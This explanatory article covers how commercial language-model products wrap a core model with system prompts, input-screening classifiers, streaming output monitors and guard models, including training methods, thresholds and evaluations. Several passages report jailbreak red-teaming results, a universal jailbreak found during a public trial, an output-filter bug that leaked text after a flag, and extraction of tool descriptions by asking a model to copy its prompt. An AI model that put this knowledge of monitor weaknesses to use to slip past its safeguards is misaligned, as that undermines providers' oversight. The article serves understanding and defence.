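# How commercial language-model products combine a core model with input screening, output filtering and memory summarising

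## What parts make up a commercial language-model product?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. Commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, are larger products built around a core model of this kind, which writes the answer the user reads. Auxiliary models screen requests, check answers, or turn conversations into notes for later use. Ordinary software routes text between the parts.

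Engineers call a product that combines a model with other components a compound AI system. The term comes from a 2024 blog post by Berkeley AI Research, a laboratory at the University of California. Databricks, a software company, describes these systems as tackling AI tasks "by combining multiple interacting components". A model is a single set of learned numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines a compound system as at least one AI model plus components that manipulate the data in ways the model did not learn, such as a search step or a tool. In CSET's example, a carmaker can build object recognition as a compound system, by training one network for the cameras and another for the laser sensors and combining their predictions, or as a model, by training one network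 on all the signals together.

Products that share a model can differ because of the system around it. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 under separate names, but they are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

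Developers can also move work from the surrounding system into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models, describes a small example. OpenAI used to give its models extra instructions not to overwrite a user's own changes to files. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to avoid this and dropped the extra instructions. The training more or less replaced the instructions. Sol, the largest of the three models, scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites (0.83 against 0.88), and both scored 0.44 when the test also required a correct result.

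A published safety figure may describe only part of a product. OpenAI, for example, runs its tests for disallowed content on the core model without the surrounding safeguards, so the results don't measure how the whole product performs.

### Tokens, the context window and the system prompt

Models read and write text as tokens, which are often short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. The core model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it.

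The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what takes up room in it: standing instructions, every earlier message, documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the answer itself, including any "thinking" the model writes before it answers. The model has no other access to the conversation, so at each turn the product resends the whole earlier exchange with the new message at the end. Caching makes the repeated part cheaper but does not free any room.

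Anthropic's newest models have context windows of one million tokens, and its other models have windows of 200,000. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which Anthropic calls context rot, so what the product puts into the window matters even when there is space left. Products handle a full window differently. A request that is already too long produces an error, and an answer that reaches the limit stops there. Chat applications can drop the oldest material or use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary.

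The system prompt is a block of instructions that the provider or a developer places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt in Claude's own apps supplies recent information, such as Anthropic's current products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Developers who use the model through the API, the interface that lets other programs call it, do not get these updates. A system prompt can also hold safety rules. When GPT-5.6 operates a computer for someone, the system message contains the rules on when it must ask for confirmation, such as before a payment. OpenAI says one reason for putting the rules there is that it can change them as soon as a problem turns up.

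### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

Many of the auxiliary models are classifiers, which sort an input into categories and write nothing for the user to read. A safety classifier scores text against a written policy. OpenAI's developer guide says that its moderation model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A higher score means higher confidence that the category applies. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

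The classifier gives a text a score, *s*, and the system flags the text if *s* is at least a chosen threshold, *t*. A system with a threshold of 0.5 flags a message that scores 0.6, while a system with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. Lowering *t* raises both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases the classifier flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

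Providers accept more wrongly blocked requests where they fear the most serious harm. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. A blocked request is therefore weak evidence about the person who sent it. Classifier scores in general call for the same caution. OpenAI warns developers that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and that rules tied to particular scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model.

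### One message, step by step

Suppose a user attaches a blood-test report to a chat and asks what a raised value means. Anthropic and OpenAI each document parts of what happens next, though their products differ in detail.

Before any model runs, software joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any stored notes about the user or the project, the earlier conversation, the attached report and the new question into one long text. Anthropic's illustration of a Claude Code session includes, before the user types anything, 4,200 tokens for the system prompt, 680 for notes from earlier sessions and 280 for details of the computer running Claude Code. Together these take up 5,160 tokens, under 3% of a 200,000-token window.

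Input screening comes next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that classifiers run on every request to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, and that they check everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results, material from connected services and the latest message. They check the blood-test report as well as the question, so a user's request can be blocked because of text that someone else wrote.

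If input screening flags nothing, the core model starts to generate. It may produce reasoning before its answer, and it may call a tool. If it calls a web search, for example, the software runs the search and adds the results to the context window, and the model continues. A product designed to screen everything the model reads must therefore do some of its input screening after generation has begun.

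Output filtering runs while the core model generates its answer or afterwards. In GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, classifiers for higher-risk uses monitor the core model's internal activity as it generates text. If this activity suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes the stream. A question about a blood test should normally pass without a pause.

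The user receives the answer in pieces as the core model produces it. If a classifier had flagged the request to Fable 5, a less capable model would have answered instead by default, with a notice and a label naming that model.

Some components run after the reply has been delivered. Claude Code keeps notes on what it has learned, such as build commands and mistakes to avoid, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever limit comes first, into the next session. Chatbots can store single facts (saved memory) or have a background process write a profile of the user (synthesised memory). The provider may also continue to monitor conversations. OpenAI runs automated systems that search across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal, and it can escalate an account to closer automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer.

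Providers outline this route but keep much of the wording inside it private. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core system prompt, which is used in only some of the chats that have web search turned off. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, points out that the published prompts also leave out the tool descriptions, which he considers arguably more important for anyone who wants to get the most out of the product. He obtained them by asking Claude for an exact copy. The copy is reasonable evidence of the wording, because tool descriptions are in the context window and the model can repeat them. But it doesn't confirm the wording, because models sometimes misquote and outsiders have no original to compare it with.

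The safety classifiers are harder to inspect from outside. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, the exact policy wording and live feedback on classifier labels, which it described as access that real attackers would not have. Ordinary users do not have this access either. The published designs also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has its own safeguards section, followed in November, four months after the GPT-5.6 card.

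### Three ways to specialise a component

Developers adapt the parts along this route to their jobs in different ways, and the method affects how much each part costs to maintain and which mistakes it is likely to share with the core model.

A provider can build a safety component by training a separate model. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems, which it trains on data derived from a written set of rules. OpenAI has a moderation model and, for GPT-5.6, a "safety reasoner" specially trained to decide which part of a list of threats, if any, an answer falls under. Because such a component reads ordinary text, it can in principle stay in service when the provider replaces the core model. OpenAI also trains GPT-5.6's own refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the two, so that a request that gets past one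 should not get past the other for that reason alone.

Another way is to call the core model again with the same weights but different instructions, perhaps to summarise a conversation instead of answering it. CSET lists several calls to one model among the things that a compound system may combine. This requires no extra training, and the helper improves whenever the core model does. The drawback, which follows from OpenAI's point about decorrelation, is that a model checking its own work under a new prompt probably keeps many of its blind spots. This arrangement is also the hardest to confirm from outside. Anthropic calls the stored notes in Claude Code "Claude's notes to itself", which suggests a call to the same model, but Claude is the name of a family of models, and the phrase does not show which one writes the notes.

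The remaining way is to attach a small classifier, called an activation probe, to the core model itself. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations, which carry information about the text it is processing and what it is about to write. The probe takes these numbers as input instead of the text, and the core model has to compute them anyway. OpenAI calls the probes in Sol and Terra "activation classifiers" and uses them both to pause a stream and to pick out conversations on sensitive topics for the safety reasoner. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes the probes separately for each. Luna, the cheapest of the three, has no probes and relies on an older kind of topical classifier that reads text.

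### From moderation services to built-in classifiers

Safety classifiers were at first separate tools that developers added to their applications. In a 2024 guide, Google recommended filtering both the input and the output of an application and offered two services for this. The Perspective API scores comments for qualities such as toxicity, and the other service moderates text in Google's cloud. The developer sent text to the service, got scores back and decided what to do with them. OpenAI's free moderation model works the same way, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still describes its main purpose as helping developers protect their users and applications. OpenAI now also returns moderation scores together with a generated answer, which saves the developer a separate request, but the core model generates as usual and the developer still decides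 how to act on the scores. Anthropic took over that decision when it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that route queries on some topics to another model. In GPT-5.6, the provider's classifiers can stop an answer while it is being generated. The older services remain available, so a single message to a third-party application may pass through both the developer's filter and the provider's.

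## How is a safety classifier trained to screen inputs?

A safety classifier is trained to distinguish content its provider allows from content it forbids. OpenAI trained its older moderation models on thousands of examples that people had selected and labelled. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier infers the provider's policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, without being given the policy itself. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and retraining.

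*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker method, in which language models write the training examples from a written policy. The Anthropic team wanted to stop chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The written policy

Anthropic calls the policy a constitution. It lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content the classifier should block or allow. Anthropic's blog post about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

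The team's published constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also forbids help with getting around export controls and suppliers' checks. The much longer list of allowed content covers the uses of common medicines, the chemistry of baking, soap and fireworks, and laboratory safety rules. It also includes harmful topics unrelated to chemical weapons, such as hacking into hospitals and running a Ponzi scheme. This classifier learns to let those pass and leaves them to other safeguards.

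Adding examples generated from the allowed list raised the classifiers' robustness, meaning the share of jailbreak attempts they caught, by over 40%. This is probably because the team sets the threshold by looking at harmless traffic. If ordinary chemistry questions get high scores, the team has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and the classifiers then miss more of the harmful requests.

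A company whose assistant has a narrow job can derive its list of allowed requests from the product itself. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for its customer-facing assistants. A language model reads an assistant's code, tools and system prompt, then drafts a list of requests it should handle. An allowed list alone blocked too many legitimate requests, because nobody can list everything a customer might reasonably ask. Uber therefore adds a forbidden list and resolves any overlap between the two. The forbidden list can include harmless requests outside the assistant's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice.

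### From policy to training examples

Anthropic's team generates the examples with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The model writes requests for every category in the constitution, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals, since a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

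The team then creates more examples by changing the form of existing ones without changing their meaning. It translates and paraphrases them, varies the system prompt and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, often applying several changes to one example. The new version can keep the old label, because a question about how soap works is still harmless in French. The team also adds a pool of harmless requests collected from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

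Adding training data did not always improve the classifier. For its first prototype, the team had a model invent new attacks and added them to the training set. The team left them out of the improved version because many of the supposedly benign examples the process produced were too close to the forbidden categories, which blurred the distinction the classifier was meant to learn.

### Training the input classifier

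The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, for this one task. Software places the whole conversation inside a template that describes the task and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The model completes the sentence by classifying the dialog as harmful or not harmful, and training makes the correct completion more likely. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its prediction can also supply the score *s* that the system compares with its threshold *t*.

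The team also tried adding a new output layer that gives a number directly. This worked less well, especially for inputs, perhaps because completing a sentence is closer to what the model has already learned to do. Output filtering uses the new layer anyway, because it simplifies scoring an answer token by token.

The best classifiers were built from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had not yet been trained as an assistant. A model already trained to avoid harm has learned its own standard of harm, and may treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous when the constitution makes a finer distinction. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation in that data all generally improved robustness.

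### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the provider uses a single classifier, will accept a false positive rate of 0.1% and has 10,000 harmless conversations. It scores all of them, sorts the scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold *t* at the tenth-highest score, so that the system flags ten conversations. Harmful examples don't affect the threshold, but the provider uses them afterwards to measure how much the classifier catches. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same 0.1% limit for later Anthropic classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, as the harmless traffic.

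Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set, one for inputs and one for outputs. They tried many pairs and kept the one with the highest detection rate *D* on a set of jailbreak attempts, as long as the false positive rate *F* of the whole system stayed within fixed limits:

maximise *D*(*t*_in, *t*_out), subject to *F*(*t*_in, *t*_out) ≤ *c* on each harmless dataset

The limit *c* was 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model's rate for multi-turn WildChat conversations, 5% for single-turn WildChat requests, and 5 percentage points above the unguarded model's rate for OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much.

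Such limits hold on average, but a working chemist would meet far more false alarms than the average user. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked 3.4% of WildChat conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. On two sets of exam-style chemistry questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the easier set and 26.05% of the harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, so the team attributes the problem mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry.

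Uber first tests its screening classifier on live traffic in "shadow mode", where it labels requests but does not block them. Engineers look for legitimate requests that the policy does not cover well and add them to the allowed list.

### What the first generation achieved

Anthropic tested two versions. For the prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field, and none of them found one. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so it was not usable as a product.

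For the second version, the team expanded the allowed list, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. It then ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the system by 23.7%.

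The fall from 86% to 4.4% was measured on a deliberately hard test. The team had removed every prompt that failed against a model with no safety training, so the 86% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary attempt succeeds. The rise in refusals, 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, amounts to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic reports that it was not statistically significant. In a public trial in February 2025, one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak within the week, so the protection was not complete.

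In a smaller experiment on a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with only its own safety training. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts, although the testers had aimed their attacks at a system with both classifiers.

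The input classifier also accounted for most of the extra compute. The team's estimate is based on 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 tokens of answer. The input classifier had to process the whole input, including the earlier conversation, so it handled about 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed. Anthropic has since replaced this design with one that adds roughly 1% extra compute, according to its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

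### Supplying the policy at run time

A constitutional classifier learns its policy during training, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, takes the policy as part of its input. The developer supplies a written policy and the text to judge, and the model writes its reasoning and then a verdict. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

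OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and short borderline examples. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, though the model can handle about 10,000. The guide advises against words such as "usually", which make it unclear where a rule stops.

One sample policy in the guide is meant to keep content about dangerous activities away from teenagers. It forbids glorifying a risky stunt or helping someone attempt it, but allows safety advice, criticism and news reports that leave out the details. Several of its examples concern Benadryl, an allergy medicine, and a viral dare to take too much of it.

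| Request | Verdict under the policy |
|---|---|
| "Why is the Benadryl challenge dangerous?" | Allowed, as a discussion of safety |
| "Where can I buy Benadryl?" | Allowed |
| "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?" | Forbidden, as help with a dangerous activity |

The middle request is borderline. It names the drug and asks where to get it, but people buy allergy medicine every day, and nothing in the wording suggests the dare. A classifier that flagged any request containing the word "Benadryl" would get it wrong. The verdicts come from the policy's examples, so they show what OpenAI wants from the model, not how well it performs.

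This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. Accuracy also drops a little as the developer adds more policies to one prompt. Written reasoning takes time and compute, and in some of OpenAI's launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total compute. Delay matters especially for input screening, because the core model can't start until the classifier finishes. Pal and colleagues give this as one reason for not sending every request to a large reasoning model.

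Sharma and colleagues compared trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted to act as a classifier using written instructions and, in one variant, 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers, built on the smaller Haiku model, caught more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. The comparison is a fair test of a general-purpose model, but it predates models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained specifically to apply a policy it is given. OpenAI recommends supplying the policy at run time when the rules change quickly, examples are scarce or a slow answer is acceptable. For a stable policy that must be applied to every message, training a classifier still looks like the better choice.

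### Small encoders

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and produces a numerical summary of it. A simple final layer turns the summary into a probability for each label. Because an encoder doesn't generate text, it can be small and fast.

Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, tested an encoder with 322 million parameters that took about 22 milliseconds per request on a Huawei chip. The tests included 238 harmless legal questions that contain alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a certain article. The encoder wrongly flagged 85 of them (35.71%) before it was trained on such questions, and one afterwards.

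Specialising lowered the encoder's accuracy on a general Chinese-language safety benchmark from 60.33% to 56.81%. Chen then mixed general examples back into the training, which raised accuracy to about 64%. The legal result needs some caution because Chen built both the training data and the test from the same collection, and 238 questions are too few to estimate a rate near zero precisely. Still, the experiment is good evidence that false alarms triggered by a single word come from missing training examples, and that even a small model can learn to avoid them.

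### Open guard models

Developers who don't want to train a classifier can download one, known as a guard model. Many guard models follow a design from *Llama Guard* (2023), a paper from Meta. Meta took Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on a fairly small set of labelled conversations to sort both requests and answers into risk categories. On two public tests, the resulting model matched or beat the moderation tools of the time. Meta published the weights, and other companies built on them. NVIDIA made its first Aegis guard models by training Llama Guard further, according to *Opir* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers.

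By 2026 there were many such models. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, gives these details for some of those it tested:

| Guard model | Built on | Parameters | Year | Training examples | Accepts the user's own categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | 2 or 9 billion | 2024 | 10,500 | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 | 12 billion | 2025 | Not given | No |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen 3 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 2025 | 1.19 million | No |
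| Nemotron Safety Guard | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2025 | 514,617 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | 20 billion | 2025 | Not given | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen 3 | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2026 | 2.80 million | Yes |

The distinction in the last column between built-in and run-time policies is partly one of degree, because a model can accept a new category in its prompt and still apply it poorly if nothing similar appeared in its training. The original Llama Guard paper says that users can adjust the categories in the prompt, while TRACE lists the later versions as fixed and OpenAI's guide calls the family "prebaked". Some models offer both, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, which has a fast mode that only classifies and a slower one that reasons about a custom policy.

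Guard models also differ in what they check. IBM's Granite Guardian can test whether an answer is grounded in the documents that a search step retrieved. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of supervision systems, includes Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, whose two versions have only 22 million and 86 million parameters. *UniGuard* (2026) describes Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 as widely used. Researchers use them as standard points of comparison, but this does not show how many commercial products run them.

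### What a request leaves open

An input classifier has to estimate whether the core model's answer would be harmful before the model has written any of it. The same question about a chemical process could lead the model to refuse, explain the process in general terms found in any textbook, or give a working procedure. The input also usually doesn't reveal the person's purpose. Under the Benadryl policy, the verdict changes only when a person states their purpose, so someone who has the same purpose but leaves it out gets the same verdict as someone with hay fever.

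Some harmful requests also look harmless by themselves and become recognisable only once the core model begins to answer, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they tested the first generation further. The first generation's output classifier processed the answer without the request, so it might not have been able to assess a reply in a code or an invented language. The designers therefore trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up such a code or language with the model, whatever the content. This rule could have blocked a novelist who wanted help with a made-up language.

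Anthropic later moved to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues took an unchanged input classifier and kept running it as the model generated the answer, so they did not need a new training method.

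## How can a second model check an answer as it is being written?

A provider can check an answer after the core model has finished it, or in pieces while the core model is still writing. A check at the end lets the classifier judge the whole text. But chat products normally stream their answers, so the user may have read most of the text before a final check runs.

### Holding the answer back or checking it as it streams

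A product that checks only finished answers has two options, as Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Judgment to Interference*. It can show the text immediately and withdraw it if the check fails, but by then the user has already seen the harmful part. Or it can hold the text back until the check is done, which makes everyone wait, including people with harmless questions.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding back one sentence at a time. When the core model finishes a sentence, a guard model checks it together with the request and everything written so far. Meanwhile, the core model writes the next sentence. The product shows each sentence once it passes, so the user stays about one sentence behind the core model.

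The team estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens. Its software split them at punctuation into 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. For a core model that writes 80 tokens a second, those figures give the following times:

| Method | First text appears after | Answer is complete after | Unchecked text the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
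| Show at once, check at the end | 0.01 s | 2.00 s | The whole answer |
| Hold back the whole answer | 2.04 s | 2.04 s | None |
| Stop writing during each check | 0.16 s | 2.58 s | None |
| Check each chunk while writing the next | 0.16 s | 2.04 s | None |

In the last row, most of the checking time adds no delay, because the guard checks each chunk in 36 milliseconds while the core model takes 125 to write the next. If the core model writes faster than the guard can check, the added delay grows, rising from 36 milliseconds to about 103 at 320 tokens a second. These figures are simulated, and a busy service where checks have to queue could be slower.

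Holding back the whole answer makes users wait much longer when answers are long. At 80 tokens a second, a 2,000-token answer would leave the user with an empty screen for 25 seconds. With sentence-by-sentence checking, the first text would still appear after about 0.16 seconds.

If the guard detects harm only in the third sentence of an answer, the user already has the first two, which passed their checks. SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences across five tests. Stopping early also saves computing, because the core model doesn't write the rest. The average saving per unsafe answer ranged from 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the test.

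The surrounding software also has to act promptly on a flag. During the public testing of Anthropic's prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, 128 tokens is most of an average answer. One submission looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error rather than to a failure of the classifier.

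### One label, many prefixes

A streaming classifier has to classify a prefix, the part of the answer written so far, but training examples usually have one label for the whole exchange. That label can be wrong for the prefix, because a harmful answer can have a harmless opening.

Li and colleagues give an example of an answer that starts by saying poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a guide to poaching. The label "harmful" is right for the whole answer, but the opening is harmless on its own.

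An ordinary classifier raises many false alarms when it runs on unfinished text. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on whole answers. It flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it judged them after they were finished, and about 37% when it judged them repeatedly as the text grew. Repeated checking also caught more of the harmful answers, 98% instead of 92%, but few products could accept so many interruptions to harmless answers.

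Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern in published guard models. On their test, which includes the core model's reasoning as well as its answers, four guards designed for finished text flagged between 27% and 59% of harmless cases at some point. A version of Qwen3Guard designed for streaming flagged about 13%.

### How the first output classifier was trained

Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's first output classifier to predict, after every token, whether the finished answer would be harmful. Suppose an answer has *T* tokens and a label *y*, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. After token *t*, the classifier gives a probability *p*_t that the whole answer is harmful. Training minimises this loss:

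*L* = *λ* · *L*_next + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*_t), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty for a wrong prediction. It equals −log *p*_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*_t) for a harmless one, so it penalises a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. *L*_next is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token. The team kept it in the loss to discourage overfitting, and *λ* sets its weight.

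The sum gives every prefix the label of the finished answer, so the classifier has to forecast whether the answer will end up harmful. If a share *q* of the training answers with a certain opening end up harmful, predicting *p* = *q* gives the lowest average penalty for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which two answers share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. Training then pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 could stop both answers there.

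The team also had to account for the fact that a flag is final, because the product stops the answer and can't take the decision back. It therefore changed how it calculated *p*_t during training. If *s*_t is the classifier's score at token *t* alone, then

*p*_t = (1 − *ω*) · *s*_t + *ω* · max(*s*_1, …, *s*_t)

The second term is the highest score so far. If the classifier gives one high score early in a harmless answer, the maximum stays high and adds to the penalty at every later token. The classifier therefore learns not to raise an alarm until it is confident. Using the maximum from the start made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token produces a learning signal. The team instead began with *ω* = 0, so that every token counted separately, and raised *ω* steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

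This discourages early alarms but does not remove the original problem, because the loss still penalises a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues addressed that more directly when they trained activation probes, by weighting the loss at each position in the answer by an amount that grows exponentially with the probe's score there. A low score on a harmless opening then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident alarm in a harmless answer adds a lot. On a fixed set of recorded jailbreaks, probes trained with the weighted loss let fewer attacks through than probes trained with the ordinary one.

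### Labelling the point where harm begins

Another solution is to label the parts of an answer separately. Labelling every token by hand would be expensive, so recent streaming guards mostly rely on automated labelling.

Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence in 29,000 pairs of requests and answers. Within the harmful sentences, they marked nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left words such as prepositions unmarked. In the harmful answers to harmful requests, 46% of the sentences were harmful, so labelling each whole answer as harmful would have mislabelled more than half of the sentences. Marking words by type is crude, as the team acknowledges, because harm often depends on how words combine.

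The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method for finding the first unsafe token in an answer. Several language models continue the answer from each prefix, meaning the text up to a given token. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial, that prefix becomes a candidate. This test alone can flag a prefix too early, because some models drift into harmful text whatever the prefix contains. A larger model therefore assesses only the text already in the prefix. The first token that both tests flag becomes the boundary, and every token from there on is labelled unsafe or controversial.

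SentGuard's training set has about 62,000 full and partial conversations. For unsafe answers, Yu and colleagues took more of the partial examples from around the first unsafe sentence, where learning to tell safe from unsafe text matters most. On WildGuardTest, a public safety test, the classifier caught 89% of unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 61% for a version trained only on full conversations.

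### Why repeated checks cause more false alarms

A streaming guard has many chances to make a mistake in a single answer. In its tests, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if the guard triggers at any time. Suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1.6% after 16 checks and about 15% after 160. Real checks on the same answer are not independent, so the increase is usually smaller, but the false positive rate for a single check is still a poor guide to how often a product would interrupt its users.

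Developers reduce false alarms by requiring more than one warning. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor flags an answer after counting *k* harmful tokens. As they raised *k* from 1 to 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the detection rate fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low *k* for children's products and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people more.

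SentGuard checks less often, once per sentence, but it still flagged 7.41% of harmless answers on average across its five tests. This figure isn't directly comparable with the far lower 0.1% limit Anthropic set on WildChat, because safety tests concentrate on sensitive subjects, unlike most ordinary conversations.

### How well the newer guards perform

Guards trained for streaming perform much better on partial text than ordinary classifiers do. With suitable labels, the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor caught 97% of harmful answers and flagged about 2% of harmless ones. On average, it stopped a harmful answer after reading 18% of it. The Qwen team's streaming guard scored about two points lower than the version that reads finished text, a small loss in exchange for being able to stop an answer partway.

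Most of these results come from the developers' own tests. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) compares several guards on the same tests. PGuard uses the core model's internal activations instead of running a separate model on the text. The table gives each guard's average F1 over eight tests. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The table also gives the share of harmless answers each guard flagged on tests of excessive refusal and in WildChat.

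| Guard | F1 on answers | Flagged on refusal tests | Flagged in WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | 0.830 | 0.45% | 1.94% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | 0.782 | 6.24% | 9.06% |
| NExT-Guard on Qwen3-8B | 0.634 | 44.13% | 8.10% |
| PGuard on Qwen3-8B, one of three versions | 0.858 | 4.48% | 4.43% |

The Streaming Content Monitor scores 0.973 on the dataset its developers built and 0.782 on average, so its original results were a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. NExT-Guard was designed to work without token-level labels, and its many false alarms suggest that doing without them reduces accuracy. However, Alibaba ran the comparison and had to choose NExT-Guard's threshold itself, so NExT-Guard might do better in an independent test.

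PGuard flags more harmless answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream but adds little computation. On a core model with 122 billion parameters, it reduced tokens per second by 0.82% to 2.26%. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. This suggests that most unsafe answers in these tests were recognisable almost from the start, so the tests may be weak evidence of how well PGuard detects answers that become harmful later.

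### Reading the answer together with the request

Even when an answer is finished, a classifier sometimes needs the user's question to assess whether the answer is safe. For example, if the core model writes "Leave it to soak for twenty minutes, then drain it and keep the liquid," this is ordinary cooking advice if the user asked about dried mushrooms, but it could be dangerous if they asked how to extract a poison.

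Anthropic's first output classifier read the answer without the request, so the system could miss harm that is apparent only from the two together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both.

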